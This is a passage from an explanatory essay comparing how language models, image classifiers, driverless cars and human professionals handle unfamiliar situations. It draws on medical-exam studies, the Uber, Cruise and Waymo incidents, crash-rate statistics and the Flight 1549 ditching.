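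Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed, but the altered version sets a different task. In the original, the right option only has to look better than the others, while in the altered version the test-taker has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Someone who correctly rules out each of three wrong options 93% of the time, independently, would rule out all three only about 80% of the time (0.93³). The clinician's check also suggests that second-best options were often defensible, since 32 of the 100 altered questions did not make it into the test.

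We should therefore expect even a good reasoner to lose some points, but we can't say how many without physicians' scores. The same reason explains the differences between models less well. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same score on the original questions, yet Claude lost almost four times as many points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Bedi and colleagues did not measure any model's confidence.

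### A patient without a brain

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both physicians and language models in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 new questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each meant to trigger a habitual response that would be wrong in that case. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians then took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several other models scored no better than guessing.

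One question, which Kim and colleagues print in full, concerns a lethargic 40-year-old on life support. He has an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", and was born without a brain, eyes or limbs. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. An EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, does not show a rhythm that healthy people normally have, even when staff flash lights at him. The question asks what to do immediately:

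- a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the skull
- an MRI scan of the brain to rule out a stroke
- another EEG
- additional history
- fresh frozen plasma and vitamin K, which counteract warfarin

The patient in this question has no brain, so he can't have a brain haemorrhage or a stroke, although doctors would be right to suspect a haemorrhage in almost any real patient who was drowsy and on blood thinners. Neither scan is useful, and his EEG is flat for the same reason, so repeating it wouldn't help. Plasma and vitamin K would make sense if he were bleeding somewhere else, but nothing suggests that he is. The remaining option is to take more history, for example to find out whether the lethargy is new.

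GPT-4o's answer was the plasma and vitamin K, with the explanation that the lethargy and abnormal EEG suggested a possible haemorrhage inside the skull. In a patient with a brain, suspecting a haemorrhage would be sensible and a CT scan would be the obvious choice. GPT-4o's reasoning did not change to reflect the most important fact, that this patient had no brain, which is a failure of understanding in the sense used here.

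The question is also strange because a man with no brain can't be lethargic either, so the reader has to take one impossible fact literally and overlook another. As with the stew that got "colder", a sensible person might assume that the writer meant something else. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases, and say they wanted to find weaknesses in models, not to predict how well anyone would treat patients.

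A more serious flaw is that the test itself seems to contain a shortcut. About half of the questions (53%) offer an option to gather more information. In the first 45 questions of *ptb marc*, a copy of the test posted online, that option appears 19 times and is correct every time. If the pattern holds throughout, someone who always chose it, and guessed among five options on the remaining questions, would score about 53 + 47/5, or 62%. That is higher than every model's score in the original study and nearly as high as the physicians'. The test also covers fewer than 100 separate ideas in its 100 questions, since nine of those first 45 are about a patient with no brain.

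### Whether newer models have caught up

On this test, the gap has closed. Shidara, Prem and colleagues, a team that includes most of the original researchers, gave the same questions to newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (2026). Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were not significantly different from the physicians' 66%. All four models came out in 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with stronger ones.

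Three things weaken this result somewhat. The questions had been public since February 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. The human score still came from the same five physicians, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 75%, so only a large difference would have been statistically significant. A model trained to be more cautious would also gain points simply by asking for more information.

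Caution doesn't explain everything, though. In another question, a boy with a dangerously low blood pressure reading was born without a left arm and has recently lost his right arm below the elbow. The tempting option is to recheck his blood pressure on his forehead, which is impossible. The older model o1 chose it, and its answer included the false claim that special forehead cuffs exist. GPT-5.1 gave the intended answer, which was that the reading was unreliable and the boy should be given fluids because of his other symptoms. The tempting option was a request for more information, so a habit of asking would have led to the wrong answer.

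A larger test from the same month gives a much worse picture. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started with cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, then had a language model replace the symptoms that favoured the first diagnosis with symptoms that favoured the second. The rest of the patient's story stayed the same. Their main measure, the trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which a model gives the old diagnosis again after the change:

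trap rate = (original right, altered case given the old diagnosis) / (original right)

The trap rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Original right | Both right | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 16 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

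This is close to an ideal test of understanding, because the tester changes the facts that matter while keeping the question looking the same. The two diagnoses were almost equally likely at first, so even a modest clue should have decided between them. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptoms in its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to fall into the trap because they have stronger expectations. Their figures don't clearly support this. GPT-5 had a high trap rate, but it also got both cases right more often than any other model they tested without extra tools. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of only 37%, but it got 15% of the original cases right, so it had few correct diagnoses to repeat wrongly.

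The comparison includes only models. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but they were rating the cases, which is easier than diagnosing them without knowing the intended answer. Physicians, like the models, might keep the old diagnosis quite often. The best models got barely half of the original cases right, which suggests that many of those cases are hard or ambiguous.

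### Confidence, and declining to answer

A doctor can work with a model that is often wrong if it is unsure when it is wrong. To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counted how often its answers agreed. They summarised the results with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

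Here cᵢ is the model's confidence on question i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that gets half the questions right but repeats its answer to each question in every run has a confidence of 1 throughout and scores 0.5. If its confidence were 0.5 throughout, it would score 0.25. All the leading models in the 2025 study were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so. Shidara and colleagues found that the newer reasoning models were better calibrated but still somewhat overconfident.

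Both teams suggest that a model could pass a question to a physician when its answers vary. The 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong show a limit of this approach. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of them, reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four. If it gave the same wrong answer each time on those five, it would pass none of them to a physician. It would pass on the four inconsistent questions, but the physicians averaged only 36% on this set.

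Models can also decline to answer, if the test lets them. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical tests assume the right answer is always among the options. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) added an option to decline. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got about 54% of the questions from one medical question bank right and declined only 1.4%. When the researchers altered the questions, its accuracy fell to 45% and it declined 3%, so it answered roughly half of them wrong. This is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that offering the option to decline isn't enough to make a model use it when it should.

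### A new disease and the wrong cue

In 2020, a shortcut of this kind appeared in software meant for real patients. COVID-19 was new, tests were scarce, and many groups trained classifiers to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such classifiers relied on clues to an image's source and failed in new hospitals.

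This happened because many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Hospitals label X-rays and position patients differently, so anything that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. A classifier could therefore rely on a hospital's lettering, just as grass and sand could be used to tell cows from camels in photographs. The lettering is useless at a new hospital, where it is the same on every X-ray. If the classifier calls everyone there healthy, staff who trust it will put infected patients in ordinary wards.

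DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model on images from other sources may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work in more than one place. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, more data doesn't necessarily help either, but more careful collection can. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. The same method found no such shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

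COVID-19 was new to radiologists as well as to image classifiers, but radiologists knew that lettering in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia. This wider knowledge protected them in an unfamiliar situation. A classifier trained only on labelled images cannot learn it unless somebody builds it into the data.

### When doctors stop looking too soon

Doctors have names for their own versions of this mistake. Anchoring means holding on to the first piece of information despite later evidence against it, and premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* uses the same terms to classify a model's mistakes. Its example of anchoring is a patient with epilepsy who collapses and is diagnosed with a seizure, even though his heart tracing shows a complete block.

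Ly, Shekelle and Song measured something very like anchoring in 2023, using records of about 108,000 US veterans with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a clot in the lungs, which can kill. When the reason for the visit recorded on arrival mentioned heart failure, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, compared with an average testing rate of about 13%. Within 30 days, patients with and without that mention turned out to have had clots at about the same rate, so it was a poor reason to test less. All of these doctors knew that a clot can cause breathlessness, but the mention of heart failure seems to have kept some of them from using that knowledge, much as the word "warfarin" misled GPT-4o.

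The overall rate of diagnostic error is hard to measure because many wrong diagnoses are never discovered. Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of US adults in outpatient care, or 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. In a 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, Graber and colleagues found that faulty thinking had contributed to 74, most commonly in the form of premature closure. The error rate can be far higher on unusual cases. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* describes a case for which 217 of 3,624 human respondents (6%) chose the right diagnosis, while 34% chose ulcerative colitis, a much more familiar disease. One difficult case doesn't establish a general error rate, and the respondents had only a written description.

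The fair comparison for a model's 25% or 48% on altered questions is with Kim and colleagues' five physicians, who got about a third of the same questions wrong. The 5% isn't comparable because most outpatients have common complaints, while Kim and colleagues wrote every question to mislead.

### From exam questions to patients

The obvious objection to all these tests is that whoever writes an exam question has already decided which facts matter, while a doctor has to find them, often from someone who is frightened, confused or unconscious. Exams could therefore overstate how well models would do with patients, since models are at their best when the relevant facts are in the text. Altered exams could also be unfair to models, because a doctor seeing a patient isn't given a misleading list of five options.

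Studies that reveal a case in stages support the first worry. In 2025, Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 standardised cases this way, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information. They were much worse at listing possible diagnoses early on. That weakness matters for unusual patients, because a doctor is unlikely to order the test for a rare disease that isn't on the list.

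An earlier study by Hager and colleagues tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that the models' diagnoses depended on how much information they received and in what order. The order of test results doesn't alter the disease, so this is another case of an answer changing with how the question is presented. The models Hager and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

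The best evidence on the other side is a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several kinds of diagnostic task, including difficult published cases and the records of real emergency patients in Boston. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that the model did better than physicians overall. Of these tasks, the difficult cases come closest to a fair test of unusual presentations, although the model may have read some of them in training. The model worked only from text, and the researchers say that interpreting images and examining patients at the bedside remain hard for such systems. They want prospective trials before hospitals rely on the models.

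Even a good trial of that kind might not show how well doctors or the model handle the rare patient who looks like a common case. If 1 patient in 200 is like that, a trial of 2,000 would include about ten. If the doctors missed three of them and the model missed five, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the misses would barely affect either side's overall accuracy. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to seek out and include hundreds of such patients.

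## Driverless cars in unfamiliar road events

Driverless cars encounter rare events on public roads and log, to within a fraction of a second, what their sensors and software did. After a crash, investigators can often use these logs to find the step that failed, which is seldom possible when a doctor or duty officer makes an error.

A driverless car's software can fail in different ways. It can fail at perception by missing an object or mislabeling it. It can also detect the object but get its position or future path wrong. This is a failure of the world model, the software's running account of what is around the car and what will happen next. Or the software can follow a rule that engineers wrote, which works in most situations but does harm in the current one. Because driverless cars combine learned parts with hand-written rules, a bizarre failure isn't necessarily a failure of pattern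 recognition.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Software was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed how the software had classified her.

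| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
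| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Stopping from a speed v within a distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d). At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 44.8 mph (20 m/s) and was about 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact, so a deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 m/s².

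The software didn't brake for the woman crossing the road because it never labelled her a pedestrian and never predicted that she would keep crossing. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along a lane. It also assigned each object a likely goal based on its type, and for a bicycle in a traffic lane, that was normally to travel with the traffic. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

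The last failure was in the braking rules. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. After that second, if braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

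The software's perception failed first when it mislabelled the woman, but this was fatal only because of how engineers had designed the rest of the system. A system that kept an unidentified object's movement history could have predicted her path without knowing what she was. It would have needed only a very modest understanding that things moving across the road will probably keep doing so.

The situation was novel mainly for the software. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a count in June found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in a day.

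Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, Volvo's system also has to recognise pedestrians by their likeness to other pedestrians, which suggests that Uber's design was more to blame than pattern recognition in general. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

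An attentive driver would probably have done better. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. At 45 mph, the car would take more than nine seconds to cover that distance. The officer knew where to look, which made the colleague easier to spot, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

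The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the moving part of the trip looking down. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. People who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop watching it, a tendency closely related to automation bias, and the operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. She presumably understood what a pedestrian would do next, but she could not use that understanding while looking at her phone.

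### A collision that the software misread

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was a much stranger event. A pedestrian had crossed the lane of a driverless Cruise car against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her. Cruise (2024) later published a report by its lawyers that included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. It gives this sequence, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

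1. **2.9 seconds before:** the Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and carries her forward.
2. **0.78 seconds before:** she lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it.
3. **0.25 seconds before:** the software orders the car to brake and steer.
4. **Impact:** the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her.
5. **1.78 seconds after:** the car stops.
6. **1.83 seconds after:** it starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.
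7. **8.8 seconds after:** it stops for good.

The software correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled, it classified her only intermittently, and just before the driverless car hit her, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. From this poor data, the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and labeled the collision a side impact.

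The mistake then led to a second injury because of how the car was designed to respond to collisions. After a frontal collision with a person, it was supposed to make an emergency stop and remain stopped. After a less serious side impact, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the edge wrongly, so it kept driving. Moving out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, but the rule wasn't designed for a person under the car. The car stopped again only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

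The software had already failed in a less obvious way. Nearly five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own route, and did not consider what would happen if they hit each other. This is the kind of failure we would expect if the argument about machines is right, because predicting the effects of somebody else's crash requires a model of how the whole scene works.

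An ordinary driver might not have avoided her, though. Exponent assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and a little over a second more to stop from that speed. Stopping would therefore take at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the two impacts. Exponent says some drivers would have reacted to the Nissan's collision, while others might not have noticed it because of glare or the car's windscreen pillar.

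Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical. He cites Exponent's calculation that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. (Exponent also wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with that calculation.) The software took about half a second to respond after she landed, which is faster than a person but was too slow here, and Koopman notes that the industry advertises superhuman reactions. He also objects that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing the car's lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

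There is no such dispute about the dragging. Exponent says that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. A driver could know this from a bump and a scream without knowing where the pedestrian was. The software instead produced a precise but wrong location for the pedestrian, and the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move.

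Horror would stop most people from driving on, although the human driver in this crash, who was in a Nissan, hit a pedestrian without braking and then fled. A rule can also stop a driverless car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that an updated car would have stayed where it was.

The sources have a stake in the matter. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Cruise also initially failed to explain the dragging to regulators. Much of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so outsiders cannot check exactly how the software assigned the impact to the side of the car.

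### A city full of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled in the streets, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In this case the cars recognised the situation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also request human confirmation that it is safe to go, and the blackout produced so many requests that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a company director told the city that the cars had coped at first and that the trouble came as the outage went on into the evening.

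An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and blocking the streets. A car that sends a new request will wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though the staff are answering four times as many requests as usual.

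Local News Matters reports that more than 1,500 vehicles became inoperable, though the figure may count stops instead of cars. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city called the line 31 times. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A filing by San Francisco describes three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

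Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, cites the outage to illustrate his claim that the more unfamiliar the surroundings, the more likely driverless cars are to freeze or "crash in inhuman ways". The cars did freeze, but dark signals were not new to them, and they handled these well for a while. The number of dark signals at once was new, and it exposed a rule based on the assumption that uncertain cases would be rare and unrelated. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

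The cars' world model was still incomplete. A driver who sees dark shop windows and streetlights knows that the power is out and that the next signal will probably be dark too, so the driver doesn't need to ask anyone about each junction. Waymo's fix supplies that knowledge from outside. In a regional outage, the company can now send the fleet an instruction so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as the director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

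Most ordinary drivers would have kept moving, as they are legally expected to, but not necessarily safely. The city asked residents to stay at home that night, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Without a comparison of crashes at dark junctions, nobody can say whether the Waymo cars that kept moving were safer than the drivers around them.

Stopping when in doubt is often the cautious choice for a single car. It also follows the usual way to handle unfamiliar inputs, which is to detect them and pass them to a person. The blackout showed a weakness in this approach, because an event that confuses one car can confuse all of them in the same hour.

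### What the crash rates show

We can't judge how safe driverless cars are overall from three bad events, and the broader evidence is favorable. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same places.

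| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 96% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Suspected serious injury or worse, all types | 85% |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in junction crashes runs from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash in the study was significantly more common for Waymo. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on two crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. Two crashes would be unsurprising if the true average over that distance were anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about 44% to 98%. Noema's later figure of 94% is based on more miles, but it is also a company comparison.

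The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault, which works against Waymo. Several other features of the comparison work in its favour, or might:

- Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the company supplied the mileage. The crash reports come from a federal database to which companies must report.
- Many human crashes never reach the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for them, on an estimate that about 32% go unreported. This matters less than one might expect. Without the adjustment, a 96% reduction would still be about 94%.
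- The human average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- Waymo can withdraw its cars when conditions become too difficult, as it did during the blackout, while many human drivers still have to get home.
- A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it doesn't count as a crash.

A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection about old cars, because it also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models that have modern safety equipment. Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims. The study used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, so it did not depend on police reports.

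The objection about drunk and distracted drivers is the most relevant to the argument about understanding. Drunk drivers belong in an estimate of whether driverless cars would reduce injuries in a city, because they are on the roads. But their crashes don't show how well sober people understand the road, so they should be left out when comparing people's understanding of traffic with software's. Much of Waymo's advantage may come from never being tired, drunk or distracted, and from looking in every direction at once, none of which requires it to understand a strange scene better than a person would.

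### How a fleet can be safer on average and worse in rare events

Strange events make up a tiny share of driving, so they barely affect the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 mile in 10,000 involves something truly unusual. On ordinary miles, human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and the machine has 85% fewer. On the unusual miles, people crash ten times as often as they normally do, and the machine crashes 20 times as often as people. Over 100 million miles, the expected numbers of serious crashes are:

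| | Human drivers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miles (99,990,000) | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| Unusual miles (10,000) | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Total | 20.02 | 3.4 |

The driverless car is 20 times as dangerous as human drivers in unusual situations but still has 83% fewer serious crashes overall. It would have to be about 850 times as dangerous in those situations to have as many overall. The overall figure is clearly the better guide for someone choosing a taxi.

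A car's average failure rate is a worse guide for a city, because the cars in a fleet share their software. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of stalling at a junction during an outage, about ten will stall, and hardly ever more than 25. Emergency services can work around ten stalled cars. If 1,000 driverless cars each have the same 1% chance because of a shared flaw that stops either all of them or none, the expected number is still ten, but the whole fleet stalls in one outage in a hundred.

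Average performance is also a poor guide if one unusual event could do more harm than the system prevents in all the ordinary ones. No single car crash is that bad, but a false report of a nuclear attack might be. A nuclear warning system would therefore have to be judged on how it handles unusual signals, even if its record was otherwise excellent.

### How many miles it takes to show that something is rare

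In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = exp(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, one needs a death-free distance so long that a fleet with rate r would manage it no more than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives:

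n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive the distance needed. If one death occurred, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo reported a total of more than 100 million miles in December 2025. Its cars have been present at fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The simple calculation for zero deaths therefore doesn't apply when deaths are counted regardless of fault, which is why published comparisons concentrate on injuries. Humans have about 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so 13 million miles without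 one would be enough to show a lower rate.

The calculation assumes that future miles will be like past ones and that the software stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful. If a company updates its software every few weeks, then strictly speaking its earlier miles were driven by a different version, though it would be unreasonable to discard all the earlier evidence after each small change.

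Safety in rare situations is harder to demonstrate than a low death rate, because more ordinary driving adds little evidence. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a fleet would seriously fail in fewer than 1 in 100 citywide blackouts. The fleet would have to get through 299 blackouts in a row without a serious failure (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). No city will have that many. A regulator has to rely on simulations, staged tests and an examination of the design, and each of these requires somebody to have thought of blackouts first. An engineer who had asked what would happen if every car requested help at once could have found Waymo's problem with a simple calculation.

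People's ability to handle blackouts is just as hard to measure. We tend to trust it because we can imagine what we would do ourselves, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, since few people imagine themselves fleeing the scene or watching television while driving.

### Investigations in 2026

Officials' questions about Waymo in 2026 were mostly about its cars' judgment in particular situations, which the average crash rate doesn't measure. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them passed school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing. In January the NTSB opened an investigation into repeated incidents in Austin, where the school district said that some had happened after Waymo changed its software. Stopped school buses are common, and every learner driver knows the rule about them. So the cars either failed to recognise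 when the rule applied or did the wrong thing after recognising it, and the second fault would be much easier to fix.

San Francisco had more trouble with Waymo's cars after the blackout. KQED reports that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry about a Waymo traffic breakdown on 4 July, and that the mayor wrote a letter about the company's cars. An instruction for dark signals does not help in a traffic jam with another cause. Cummings makes the same point about leafy stop signs.

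On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is plausible, since the software can start braking sooner than a person can, but the comparison covers only what happens once the child is visible. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. A careful driver who knows that children run out from behind parked cars would already have been going slower than 17 mph.

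## Pilots and fire commanders in unfamiliar emergencies

Drunk and distracted drivers make it hard to compare people with driverless cars. Airline pilots are a better test of how people handle unfamiliar emergencies, because airlines select and train them for emergencies and flight recorders show what they did second by second. In 2009, two crews faced emergencies that their training had not prepared them for, and one crew saved everyone on board while the other lost control of an aircraft that could still fly.

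### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the times, here counted from the bird strike:

- **3 seconds:** the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, notices that both engines are slowing down.
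- **10 seconds:** he starts the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity.
- **12 seconds:** he takes over the controls from the first officer.
- **22 seconds:** he radios that they are turning back to LaGuardia.
- **54 seconds:** offered a runway there, he says they can't reach it and may end up in the Hudson River.
- **95 seconds:** he asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey.
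- **134 seconds:** he rules out Teterboro too.
- **212 seconds:** the aircraft lands on the river.

All 155 people survived, five of them with serious injuries.

Sullenberger changed his plan within about half a minute. He told investigators that the aircraft was too low and slow and was heading away from LaGuardia, and that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice". If he had turned back and couldn't reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. This is understanding in the sense used here, because he predicted the result of an action before trying it. His nearly 20,000 flying hours probably helped him judge how far the aircraft would glide.

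The crew had never practised anything like this. US Airways simulated the loss of both engines at 25,000 feet, and the exercise ended once the pilots had restarted one, usually at 8,000 to 10,000 feet, so they never practised landing without power. Pilots learned about ditching only in the classroom, from slides about a checklist that assumed a working engine. Airbus had written the checklist for losing both engines for failures above 20,000 feet. It was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it.

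The familiar procedure also misled them. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were still burning fuel. The geese had damaged the engines too badly for them to produce enough thrust, but the crew had no instrument that showed this. The attempt did no harm, because Sullenberger was flying the aircraft and looking for a place to land.

Other parts of their training did help. Sullenberger credited practice in teamwork, and the first officer, who had just finished his A320 course, knew at once which checklist to open.

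### Help and hindrance from the automation

Starting the auxiliary power unit turned out to be critical. The checklist put it so late that the crew would never have reached it, but Sullenberger did it from the start. It kept the flight computers in their normal mode, in which the software prevents a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.)

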